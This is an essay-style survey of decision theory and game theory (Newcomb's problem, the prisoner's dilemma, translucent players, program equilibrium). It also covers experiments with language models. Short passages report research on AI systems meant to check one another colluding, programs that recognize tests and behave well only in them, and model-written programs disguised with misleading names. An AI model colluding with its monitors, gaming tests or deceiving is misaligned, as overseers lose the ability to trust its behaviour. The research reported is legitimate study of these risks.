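One reply is that people seldom know which of their dealings will be the last. Gregory Kavka pointed out that backward reasoning needs only an upper limit on the number of rounds, and everyone's dealings have one. A shopkeeper and a customer, for example, can be sure they won't do business a trillion times. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the reasoning has to start from a particular round. The shopkeeper and customer would both have to know in advance the day when too little future business remains to matter, and each would have to know that the other knew it. People rarely know this about a shop, though they do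 know it about the sale of a house or the last week in a job.

When people do know that a deal is the last, a good record is less informative than it looks. In the 1982 model, a calculating Row and a tit-for-tat Row behave identically until the end is near, so hundreds of rounds of good behavior leave Column as unsure as he was at the start. Suppose Hume's farmers have one harvest left. The neighbor gets 3 points if he helps and the farmer returns the favor, 0 if he helps and the farmer doesn't, and 1 if he stays at home. He should help if he thinks the chance that the farmer will return the favor is above one third. He has to base that estimate on something other than how the farmer behaved when there were more harvests to come. If he can judge the farmer's character in some other way, the farmer is in the same position as Parfit's driver.

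Acts that others may not notice weaken reputation gradually. Let m be the probability that people find out about a defection, after which nobody cooperates with the defector again. Defecting gains T − R now and puts R − P at risk in every later round, so cooperation requires

δ ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + m(R − P))

For an exchange of favors with the usual points, and for the driver who keeps breaking down, this gives:

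| Chance that others find out | δ needed for an exchange of favors | δ needed for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.091 |
| 0% | no value is enough | no value is enough |

Reputation can protect very valuable relationships even when cheating is hard to detect, but it does little to protect small favors done in private. Krellner and Han assume that everyone observes every meeting, and they leave open whether cooperation would survive if people missed some.

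First meetings are less of a problem when people have heard about each other. Players in Krellner and Han's simulation often trust someone they have never dealt with, because they have watched how that person treated others. But the simulation also starts everyone with a good reputation. Real newcomers don't always have one, and anyone who trusts a newcomer with no record is predicting their behavior on other grounds.

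Binmore thinks that much of this trust is habit. Slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. On his account, the game reminds them of daily life, where people meet again and can punish cheats. They therefore follow the norm that works there. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a game about contributing to a common fund with the Orma of East Africa, her assistants at once recognized it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Villagers contributed generously, although nobody in the game could punish those who didn't, as people could at home. Binmore says that people in Western societies learn to behave differently when they play such games repeatedly with new partners. He cites two surveys of these experiments, which found that about 90% of subjects ended up contributing nothing.

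This is good evidence that some one-off cooperation is a habit that people lose when it doesn't benefit them. It is weaker evidence against Gauthier or Greene, who expect honesty to benefit people only when others can recognize it. A subject who contributes to a common fund gains from being honest only if the rest of the group can tell that she is and treats her better for it. To test their view, an experiment would have to let people judge their partners before deciding how to treat them.

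In Parfit's desert, the stranded driver has no record the stranger could know of, nothing to pledge and no prospect of meeting him again. A stranger who can't tell whether the driver will pay should expect to be cheated, and so should drive on. If the stranger can tell, whether the driver gets a lift depends on whether he will pay once he is home, where reputation gives him no reason to.

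## The view that predictability belongs in the rules of the game

An ordinary payoff matrix cannot represent the stranger's insight into the driver, because each player compares her own moves while holding the other's fixed. Binmore allows people to commit only if the description of the game lists commitment as a move. Some game theorists and computer scientists similarly make prediction part of the game. They specify how one player's conduct varies with the other's, then work out what rational players would do.

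Conduct can vary in this way because plans leak, because two players think alike, or because one can read the other's instructions. Causal decision theorists can take some of these links into account but must ignore others, so it matters which link a model contains.

### Translucent players

Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) begins with two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, r, and being sued costs a large penalty, p. Suing is the dominant act, but if both firms sue, both lose. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, however, and the news may leak. Suppose a firm intends not to sue, but believes that if it changed its mind, the other firm would find out with probability ε and sue too. Suing would then gain it r but lose it εp on average, so it does better not to sue when εp is greater than r. If the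 penalty is a hundred times the reward, any chance of a leak above one in a hundred is enough to make not suing the better choice. Halpern and Pass also remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

Gauthier's translucent people reveal what kind of person they are, rather than a change of plan as these firms do. Halpern and Pass do not model the leak as an extra move, because the other firm's reaction could leak in turn, and so on without a natural end. Instead, they give each player a belief about what the other would end up doing if she switched to another strategy. Her act is rational if no alternative would give her a higher payoff, given what she thinks the other player would do *if she switched to it*. If she thinks the other's play would stay the same, this is the ordinary test for a best response.

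Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit, b. A player intends to cooperate. She thinks that the other will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she changes her mind, the other will detect it with probability α and defect as well. If she cooperates, she expects

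βb − c

If she defects, she saves the cost, but the probability that the other cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β. She then expects

(1 − α)βb

Cooperating is at least as good when βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to

αβb ≥ c

Suppose that the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, and she thinks the other is 70% likely to cooperate. The chance of detection must then be at least 1/(0.7 × 3), or about 0.48. If it is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.1 to her and defecting 1.05. If it is 0.4, defecting is worth 1.26. The condition gives these minimum chances of detection for other cases:

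| Benefit compared with cost | Other is certain to cooperate | Other is 70% likely to | Other is 50% likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.67 | 0.95 | no value is enough |
| 3 times | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 times | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.002 |

The requirement that αβ reach c/b is Lewis's threshold for Newcomb's problem in another form. If the other player counts as a predictor, her accuracy is β with a cooperator and 1 − (1 − α)β with a defector. The average is (1 + αβ)/2, and it must reach (1 + c/b)/2, where c/b takes the place of Lewis's ratio of the small prize to the large one.

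The reason for cooperating is different. In the story of the two firms, the other firm hears about the switch to a lawsuit and responds to it. The switch therefore *causes* the penalty, so a causal decision theorist would not sue. Weber's being may refill the box after seeing the agent's choice, which gives a causal decision theorist the same kind of reason. Nozick's being makes no more changes to the boxes, so a causal decision theorist standing in front of them would set α at zero.

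Strangers who play a single game over computers cannot detect each other's changes of plan, yet many cooperate. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people are so used to others detecting their intentions that they expect it in the laboratory too, where the expectation is arguably out of place. In the conference version of their paper (2016), they cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

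The model also predicts how cooperation should vary from game to game. Suppose each of N people can keep a dollar or put it into a common fund, and every dollar in the fund pays each of them ρ, which is less than a dollar. A contributor loses 1 − ρ on her own dollar. If she kept it, she would expect αβ(N − 1) of the others to notice and stop contributing, costing her ρ each. Contributing is worthwhile when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, the chance of detection, α, must be at least 0.48 in a group of four but only 0.16 in a group of ten. Experiments have found that contributions are larger in larger groups, and that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rises with its benefit and falls with its cost.

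Capraro and Halpern argue that most rival explanations do not predict all of these patterns. But the patterns concern only the direction of each effect, and Capraro and Halpern do not measure whether the players believed others could detect what they were about to do. Binmore explains the same cooperation as a habit of following norms that work in daily life. On either account, people should cooperate less as they learn that nobody in the laboratory can see what they are about to do.

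Translucency makes cooperation possible for rational players without requiring it. Halpern and Pass assume that everyone is rational, that everyone believes the others would remain rational even if she switched strategies, and so on. These assumptions exclude a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Players apply this test repeatedly, dropping the excluded strategies each time. With the usual points, cooperating can earn 3 and defecting can earn as little as 1, so neither is excluded, and the players' choices depend on what they believe about detection.

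*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) gets a single answer by assuming that the players would predict each other correctly whatever they did. The method eliminates every outcome that gives a player less than she could have guaranteed herself, then repeats this with the outcomes that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, which eliminates both outcomes where someone gets 0 and leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperating now guarantees 3, which eliminates mutual defection. In some other games, the method eliminates every outcome. Fourny suggests that the assumption may describe honest people, who behave as though everyone could read them. As a claim about real prediction, the assumption requires far more accuracy than the 48% chance of detection in the example above.

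### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn, who later argued that causal decision theorists should take one box, had already proposed a new kind of equilibrium in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (2003). It starts from a probability for each *combination* of acts, and the two players' acts need not be independent. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every act that a player might choose is at least as good as any other by the evidential formula:

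Σ p(y | x) × u(x, y) ≥ Σ p(y | x′) × u(x′, y)

Here x is an act that the player chooses with positive probability, x′ is any alternative, y ranges over the other player's acts, and u is the player's payoff. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that players maximize their expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium and their *conditional* expected payoff in a dependency equilibrium.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate half the time and make the same choice five times out of seven. A player who cooperates expects 5/7 × 3 = 15/7 points, and one who defects expects 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 1 = 15/7 points. The two expected payoffs are equal, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It gives each player about 2.1 points, compared with 1 point from mutual defection.

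If mutual cooperation is certain, nobody ever defects, so the probability of the other player's act *given* that a player defects is undefined. Spohn therefore takes the limit of a series of distributions in which every combination of acts has some probability. If mutual defection becomes rare along the series and one-sided defection becomes rare even faster, a player who defected would almost certainly be facing another defector, so defecting is worth about 1 and cooperating about 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) report in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* that Spohn warned that computing these equilibria "seems to be a messy business" and said he had no well-developed theory of them. They use algebraic geometry to begin developing one.

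Critics may fairly ask why the players' acts would be correlated, since in a matrix game they choose separately and neither act causes the other. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) says that the concept of dependency equilibrium suggests a causal loop in which the acts influence each other. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* considers a less mysterious possibility, that the players believe a common cause influences them both. It also considers the objection that game theory treats a player's choice as an intervention from outside the model, so the choice has no cause that the other player's choice could share.

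A common cause would not give a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate. If a shared upbringing made both prisoners likely to cooperate, each would still serve less time by defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related equilibrium for learning agents and proves that every dependency equilibrium is also an equilibrium of this kind when the agents share a source of signals. Such signals can explain why the players' acts match, but they do not make one player's act influence the other's.

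As with the toxin and the boxes, Spohn's answer is to include the players' *decisions* in the causal picture as well as their acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, one prisoner's decision would have to influence the other's, and the separate cells are meant to prevent that. The story would make sense if the two decided in each other's company before the police separated them, but it would then resemble the case of the two firms whose plans leak.

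### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can be linked without any leak or common cause, because each can take the other's text as input. Moshe Tennenholtz studied games of this kind in 2004, in which each player submits a program instead of a move, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) recount in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The programs read each other, and then each outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

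Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so two selfish players can cooperate in a single game. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as in the original game.

The program that looks for a copy compares two texts and does not predict anything, so it would defect against a program that differed from it only by a blank line. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls this equilibrium fragile because the players have to agree on the text beforehand. Two people who both want to cooperate but write their programs separately will end up defecting.

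In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that look for a proof about what their opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that Critch and two coauthors described in 2022. This program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Its proof system proves only true statements, so it cooperates only when its opponent does too, and nobody can exploit it.

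It is less obvious what happens when this program plays a copy of itself. Each seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on forever. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves the circle:

1. Call the statement that the program cooperates with its copy X.
2. If X has a short enough proof, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. This follows from the program's text, so the proof system can prove that *if X has a proof, then X is true*.
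3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. X therefore has a proof. If the program's limit on length is generous enough, both copies find the proof, and both cooperate.

Proof-based programs can also cooperate when their texts differ, as long as each can prove what it needs to about the other. But two programs designed to cooperate can still fail to do so. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by working out what happens when a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect meets one that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, and Duclaux and colleagues show that two such programs must make opposite moves. The program that defects by default cannot be exploited, so it defects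 and the other cooperates. The program that cooperates gets nothing, although the pair would have done well if both had used the design that defects by default.

### What the owner chooses and what the program does

The person who submits a program makes an ordinary commitment. She chooses its text before the other program moves, and her choice causes that program to cooperate or defect, whereas in Newcomb's problem the boxes are already filled when the player chooses. A causal decision theorist therefore has the same kind of reason to submit a conditional cooperator as Hume's farmer has to leave his cow with the miller. Evidential decision theory recommends the same choice.

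The program's own move resembles the choice in Newcomb's problem. Once the program has proved that its opponent will cooperate, defecting would earn it 5 points instead of 3, and a program that followed the dominance argument would defect. But the opponent of such a program would have read its text, found no proof that it would cooperate, and defected too. The program is in the position of the driver at his front door, except that it cannot reconsider. Parfit could accept every theorem about program equilibrium and still say that rational owners submit programs whose moves are irrational.

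Program equilibrium also assumes that everyone knows everyone's program, an assumption Halpern and Pass considered too strong. Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens when the programs have less information. They prove that prediction makes no difference if each player can always replace her program with another that looks the same to her opponent but makes a different move. The only equilibrium outcomes are then Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Knowing who wrote a program or how long it is helps an opponent only if it is evidence of what the program will do. Tests have the same limitation, because a program that can recognize a test can behave well in tests and badly everywhere else.

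Duclaux and colleagues studied cases between full and zero knowledge by having eight fixed programs play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They proved the outcome of nearly every pairing by computer, though two pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. When the programs could read each other fully, the game had equilibria with complete cooperation, with partial cooperation and with none. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player had at least a one-in-nine chance of choosing the program that defects by default. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and every population ended up cooperating.

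They then gave each program only probabilities for its opponent's identity. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. Cooperation appeared abruptly as this information improved. In one set of simulations, where programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed information that removed 14% of the uncertainty, and programs that required certainty needed information that removed all of it.

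Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation between programs to represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. They expect large language models to behave similarly. However, each of their players followed a fixed rule instead of reasoning about whether to cooperate. The results show how much knowledge players following such rules need to sustain cooperation. The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs and how they turn probabilities into moves.

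### Language models that write the programs

Language models can write programs for these games and can also predict what other programs will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested this ability on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognizing famous strategies by name. Models much weaker than those of late 2026 could therefore predict code well enough for many of the bargains in this literature.

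The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a game about collecting coins on a grid. The copy could see its opponent's program from the previous stage, and its own program could inspect the opponent's current code during play. The researchers told some copies simply to maximize their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others that they could mislead their opponents.

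The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage. After that they relied mainly on what had happened in earlier rounds, although the model kept adapting its programs to the opponent's earlier code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which instructions would spread if higher scores made them more common. In the coin game, the plain instruction to maximize the score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction could become stable, depending on the starting mix.

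Ordinary reciprocity could account for much of this cooperation, since the programs met for ten rounds at a time and their authors met ten times. The instructions also account for part of the difference between the groups. The cooperative copies were told to cooperate "whenever possible", and only the copies allowed to deceive used feints often. One of the latter planned to disguise a search through its opponent's replies by using names that suggested a simple rule. Its opponent could read every line, but a hurried reader might have misjudged what the program would do.

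In another test, the researchers asked a different model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, not only exact copies. Pairs of these programs, written independently, cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over 20 rounds. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. This suggests a way around the fragility of Tennenholtz's program. But the prompt also advised the model to consider starting with cooperation and to fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat players that started by cooperating would keep cooperating without comparing their code.

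### Models that learn they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) removed both the repetition and the code. They told a language model that it would play a single prisoner's dilemma, and gave its similarity to the other player as a figure between 0% and 100%. The other player could not see the model's choice or respond to it. The similarity score was only evidence about what the other player would do, so a causal decision theorist who read it that way would defect whatever the score.

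Kundu and colleagues tested nine models, with ten trials for each decision. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials when the score was 80%, but never when it was higher. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

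The score above which a model should cooperate depends on how it interprets the score. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the score is the chance that the other player follows the model's choice. If the other player otherwise defects regardless of what the model does, cooperating is better above 50%. If the other player otherwise does the opposite of the model, cooperating is better only above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, though the first was much more common.

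They also propose an equilibrium based on similarity. A strategy that everyone follows is in equilibrium if no player would gain by switching, given that each of the others would make the same switch with probability *b*. This is a Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and when *b* is 1 the players behave like exact copies and choose whatever is best for all of them. In their prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when *b* is above one half. They acknowledge that a causal decision theorist would reject this equilibrium if the similarity were only a correlation.

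The models' written reasoning is some evidence that they cooperated for evidential reasons. Another model classified the arguments and found that they focused on the player's own payoff throughout, with little concern for the players' joint welfare. The argument that similar reasoners will reach the same answer became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, and it used the dominance argument even at a score of 100%. The models thus divided much as philosophers do, but they were trained on text that includes the philosophers' arguments, and the argument a model writes may not be what produced its choice.

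The wording of the prompts had effects that evidential reasoning does not explain. Three models sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some cooperated much less when the researchers described the same relation in terms of differences. Claude's cooperation dropped to zero at high scores, but this drop disappeared when the prompt named a test that had supposedly produced the score.

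The models responded in nearly the same way to similarity scores based on decision problems and scores based on hobbies, although similar answers to decision problems are better evidence of similar play. The researchers told them that some other scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A player who reasoned evidentially would have to consider whether the score was evidence about the other player's choice, but several of these models seem to have cooperated simply because they saw a high number next to the word "similarity".

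Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to several tests and had the models play each other. With scores based on personality or moral questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores based on a very hard examination were much lower, and the models defected nearly every time. When the models judged similarity themselves from one another's answers and explanations, they rated themselves as highly similar even on that examination, where their answers had often differed. A model that makes such mistakes would be easy to manipulate with an invented score.

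### Learners whose reputation runs ahead of them

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a result about simple learning programs that receive no instructions, so prompts cannot explain it. The programs keep an estimate of each act's payoff and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Usually the payoff depends only on the situation and the act. Here it also depends on the learner's *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts.

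Their example is an experiment in which a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving may well do better in the experiment, because it prevents accidents and adds little time. But once many such cars are on the road and always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Careful driving then takes longer and loses some of its safety benefit, which the experiment could not have shown.

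In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not its next act. If the learner takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. The large prize is 10 and the small one is 5, so the average payoffs are

one-boxing: 10x

two-boxing: 10x + 5

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, whatever the probability x that the learner takes one box. But the learner's policy earns 5 + 5x on average, which is greatest when it always takes one box. A learner that keeps trying both acts finds that two-boxing pays better and chooses it more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, so the learner's estimates of both payoffs fall, but its estimate for two-boxing stays higher. If the learner's behavior settles, it settles on two-boxing and earns 5 instead of the 10 it would get by always taking one box.

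Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such a learner keeps experimenting and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every act it chooses is the best one given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that stops experimenting may stay with one-boxing, because it never finds out what two-boxing would pay. In some other problems, certain learners never settle. Suppose Death predicts which of two cities a person will choose and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin, and a learner that nearly always takes the act with the higher estimate can't settle on that.

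The learner ends up doing what causal decision theory recommends without reasoning about causes. Each time it experiments with a different act, the predictor's estimate of its policy stays the same, so it learns that two-boxing yields more, which is the conclusion of the dominance argument. If the predictor instead forecast each act with a fixed accuracy above the threshold, one-boxing would yield more on average, and the same learner would come to prefer it.

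A shopkeeper who cheated a few customers at random and studied the accounts could make the same mistake. Cheating would look profitable each time, because customers decide whether to come in based on how the shop usually treats people. If the shopkeeper therefore cheated more often, fewer customers would come. Bell and colleagues point to a kind of learner that avoids this problem by comparing the results of whole policies. Such a learner would compare a month of honest trading with a month of cheating, and so would take the lost customers into account.

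## Whether the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems

Most of this work on programs and language models uses the prisoner's dilemma, which has no predictor and no boxes. Its results apply to Newcomb's problem only if the two problems are closely related. Lewis argued in 1979 that they are the same problem. If he is right, anyone who would defect against a like-minded partner should also take both boxes, and people face Newcomb's problem every day.

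### How Lewis turns one problem into the other

Lewis begins by changing the prizes. Each prisoner, alone in a cell, sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take it or leave it. If she leaves it, she gets nothing for doing so, but her partner receives an opaque box with $1,000,000 inside. Readers who miss the prison sentences can suppose that each prisoner faces a long sentence followed by a short one, and can buy her way out of the first for $1,000,000 and out of the second for $1,000. One prisoner's winnings are:

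| | Partner leaves the $1,000 | Partner takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. In both problems, the agent can take or leave $1,000, and nothing she does now affects whether she gets the million. The only difference left is that the million depends on a prediction in one problem and on the partner's choice in the other. Lewis removes this difference by weakening the prediction in stages:

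1. Nobody has to make the prediction in advance, as long as the agent cannot affect it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* justify a prediction. A computer might send a pulse of current to a machine that fills the box, without anyone forming a belief about what the agent will do.
3. The process could be a replica of the agent, facing a replica of her choice. She gets the million if the replica leaves its $1,000.
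4. The replica can be a poor one, so another person in the same position will do. The other prisoner is such a person.

Lewis's condition on the average accuracy of the prediction shows how poor the replica can be. Applied to the two prisoners, it is equivalent to

P(partner leaves | she leaves) − P(partner leaves | she takes) > r

where r is the small prize divided by the large one. Call the left-hand side the *evidential gap*. It measures how much her own choice tells her about her partner's. With Lewis's prizes, a gap of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough for evidential decision theory to recommend leaving the $1,000. If the gap is smaller, both theories recommend taking it. Lewis thought that even then one could fairly call the situation a version of Newcomb's problem, although it no longer divides the two theories.

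Lewis's table does not fit every prisoner's dilemma, because in his version taking the small prize is worth $1,000 whatever the partner does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange that works the same way. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Bill's own cap is his small prize and Rose's is his large one.

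With the usual points of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so the better choice depends on more than the other player's average accuracy. Suppose the other player matches a cooperator 50% of the time and a defector 90% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 points on average and defecting 1.4. If we swap the two percentages, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 3. If the two accuracies are equal, cooperating is worth more only when they exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

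Others had connected the two problems before Lewis. Nozick described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in 1969, and Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, called the dilemma a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem. Brams assumed that each prisoner could predict the other, and treated one as a leader and the other as a follower. He thought this mutual predictability could resolve the dilemma, and he discussed what it might mean for arms races. Lewis did not draw this conclusion, and would take the $1,000 however alike the partners were.

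### The argument from twins

Suppose a prisoner's partner is an exact replica of her, so the two are bound to do the same thing. It seems, then, that either both keep silent or both confess. Since the first is better for her, she should keep silent. If the replica is imperfect, one might confess while the other keeps silent, but she may still expect to do better by keeping silent.

Leslie (1991) defends the argument in its strong form. He imagines a double in the other half of the universe who cannot fail to do what he does. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone the right way here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw. He admits it is not true causation, but considers it just as good for getting things done. He also thinks Lewis did not fully accept what followed from his own points about replicas.

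Binmore wrote a long rebuttal of the twin argument in 1994. He agrees that two rational players will make the same choice in a symmetrical game, but they do so because each has worked out which choice is rational. To work this out, each must consider what would happen if she chose differently while the other did not. That comparison favors defecting, so both defect. The twin argument instead rules out two of the outcomes because rational choices match, before establishing which choice is rational. And if something did force the players to act alike, there would be only one decision to make, so they would not be playing a prisoner's dilemma.

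This is a good answer to anyone who argues from shared rationality alone, because knowing that both players are rational does not tell a player what her partner would do if she herself acted irrationally. It is a weaker answer to an evidential decision theorist whose partner is an imperfect replica of her, since she only gives some outcomes more weight than others, without ruling any out. She would also refuse to hold her partner's choice fixed while varying her own, just as one-boxers refuse to hold the contents of the opaque box fixed. As Lewis said, the dispute over the prisoner's dilemma is the same as the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

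Experimenters have also had real twins play the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the twins cooperate more than strangers do, but that nothing suggests they reason this way.

### Being sure of a match

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel holds that some but not all prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. A prisoner may be nearly certain that she and her partner will choose alike simply because she is nearly certain what each of them will do. Suppose she thinks that she and her partner are each 99% likely to take the $1,000, for unrelated reasons. She should then be about 98% sure that they will choose alike. But if she leaves the $1,000, the chance that her partner does too is still 1%. Her choice gives her no evidence about her partner's, so both theories tell her to take the money.

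Emil Badici, who defended Lewis's thesis in 2023, replies that Lewis never claimed otherwise. Lewis needs the partners to *reason* alike, and two people can be sure to act alike without reasoning alike. This seems a fair reading, since Lewis states his threshold in terms of what the agent would expect given each choice. Sobel's case is still a useful warning for anyone looking for real-life Newcomb problems. If 90% of people defect, two strangers who meet at random will make the same choice 82% of the time, even if neither can infer anything about the other's choice from her own.

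Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas. To be one, the predictor as well as the agent must prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing, and a predictor who cares only about being right would be indifferent. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, points out that the predictor does not seem to be an egoist with something to gain. At most, it seems to want the agent to get something but not everything, which makes it hard to see the predictor as a second prisoner. But Lewis claims only that each prisoner's choice is like the agent's, and that likeness does not depend on what the predictor wants.

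Woodward's main objection concerns Lewis's remark that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life." Woodward says the common ones are repeated, as when countries set tariffs year after year or rival firms keep setting prices. He thinks a person in a repeated Newcomb problem does better to leave the $1,000 each time, so Lewis's advice about a single choice does not carry over. But as Schmidt-Petri argues, while accepting Lewis's identification of the two problems, repetition changes both in the same way. Woodward's objection is therefore a better argument that single-choice Newcomb problems are rare than that the two problems differ.

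### What two prisoners can do together

Susan Hurley asked in 1991 why evidential reasoning appeals to people in some cases and not in others. Few people would give up an academic career to avoid evidence that they had inherited a disease, yet many would cooperate with a like-minded partner, even if the probabilities were the same. She suggests that cooperation appeals to people for a different reason, which is that the two prisoners can bring about mutual silence together, though neither can alone. A prisoner who asks what the pair should do, and then does her part, is thinking about what their acts would cause. Someone worried about an inherited gene has no partner who could help bring about a better result.

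On Hurley's account, one-boxing appeals to people because they naturally treat the predictor as a partner in cooperation. Nothing in the story justifies this, since the predictor has already acted and need not want anything the agent can give. Sobel thought that versions in which the predictor does have a stake might leave room for such cooperative reasoning.

Hurley's suggestion would separate the two problems by people's motives, and it explains a pattern that probabilities alone do not. Someone who reasons as Hurley describes would cooperate with a very different kind of person if she expected him to do his part too, but she would be unmoved by a strong correlation between her own choice and a coin toss in another room. The suggestion does not refute Lewis, because he was comparing the arguments for each choice, not why people find them attractive. It also leaves a difficulty for each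 prisoner, who controls only her own part and gets more by taking the $1,000 whether or not her partner does his.

### Bermúdez's objections

José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that the last step of Lewis's argument destroys the dilemma. A person facing Newcomb's boxes is confident that the million depends on a prediction of her choice, whereas a prisoner knows that her million depends on her partner's choice. Bermúdez says she can regard that choice as a prediction of her own only if she is confident that her partner is a good replica of her. But then she cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently and one exploits the other. Without those outcomes, she has an easy choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

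Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, quickly rejected this argument as unsound. Mark Walker objected that Bermúdez assumed the dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor also makes two of the four outcomes of Newcomb's problem very unlikely, and people still disagree about what to do.

Badici argues that the prisoners do not need this confidence. Lewis requires only that the million depend on *some* potentially predictive process, and the partner's choice counts as one even if it predicts poorly. Suppose each prisoner thinks her partner is 60% likely to match whatever she does. The evidential gap is then 0.2, 200 times the minimum needed with Lewis's prizes, so the theories still disagree. There is also a 40% chance that one prisoner will exploit the other, so all four outcomes remain real possibilities.

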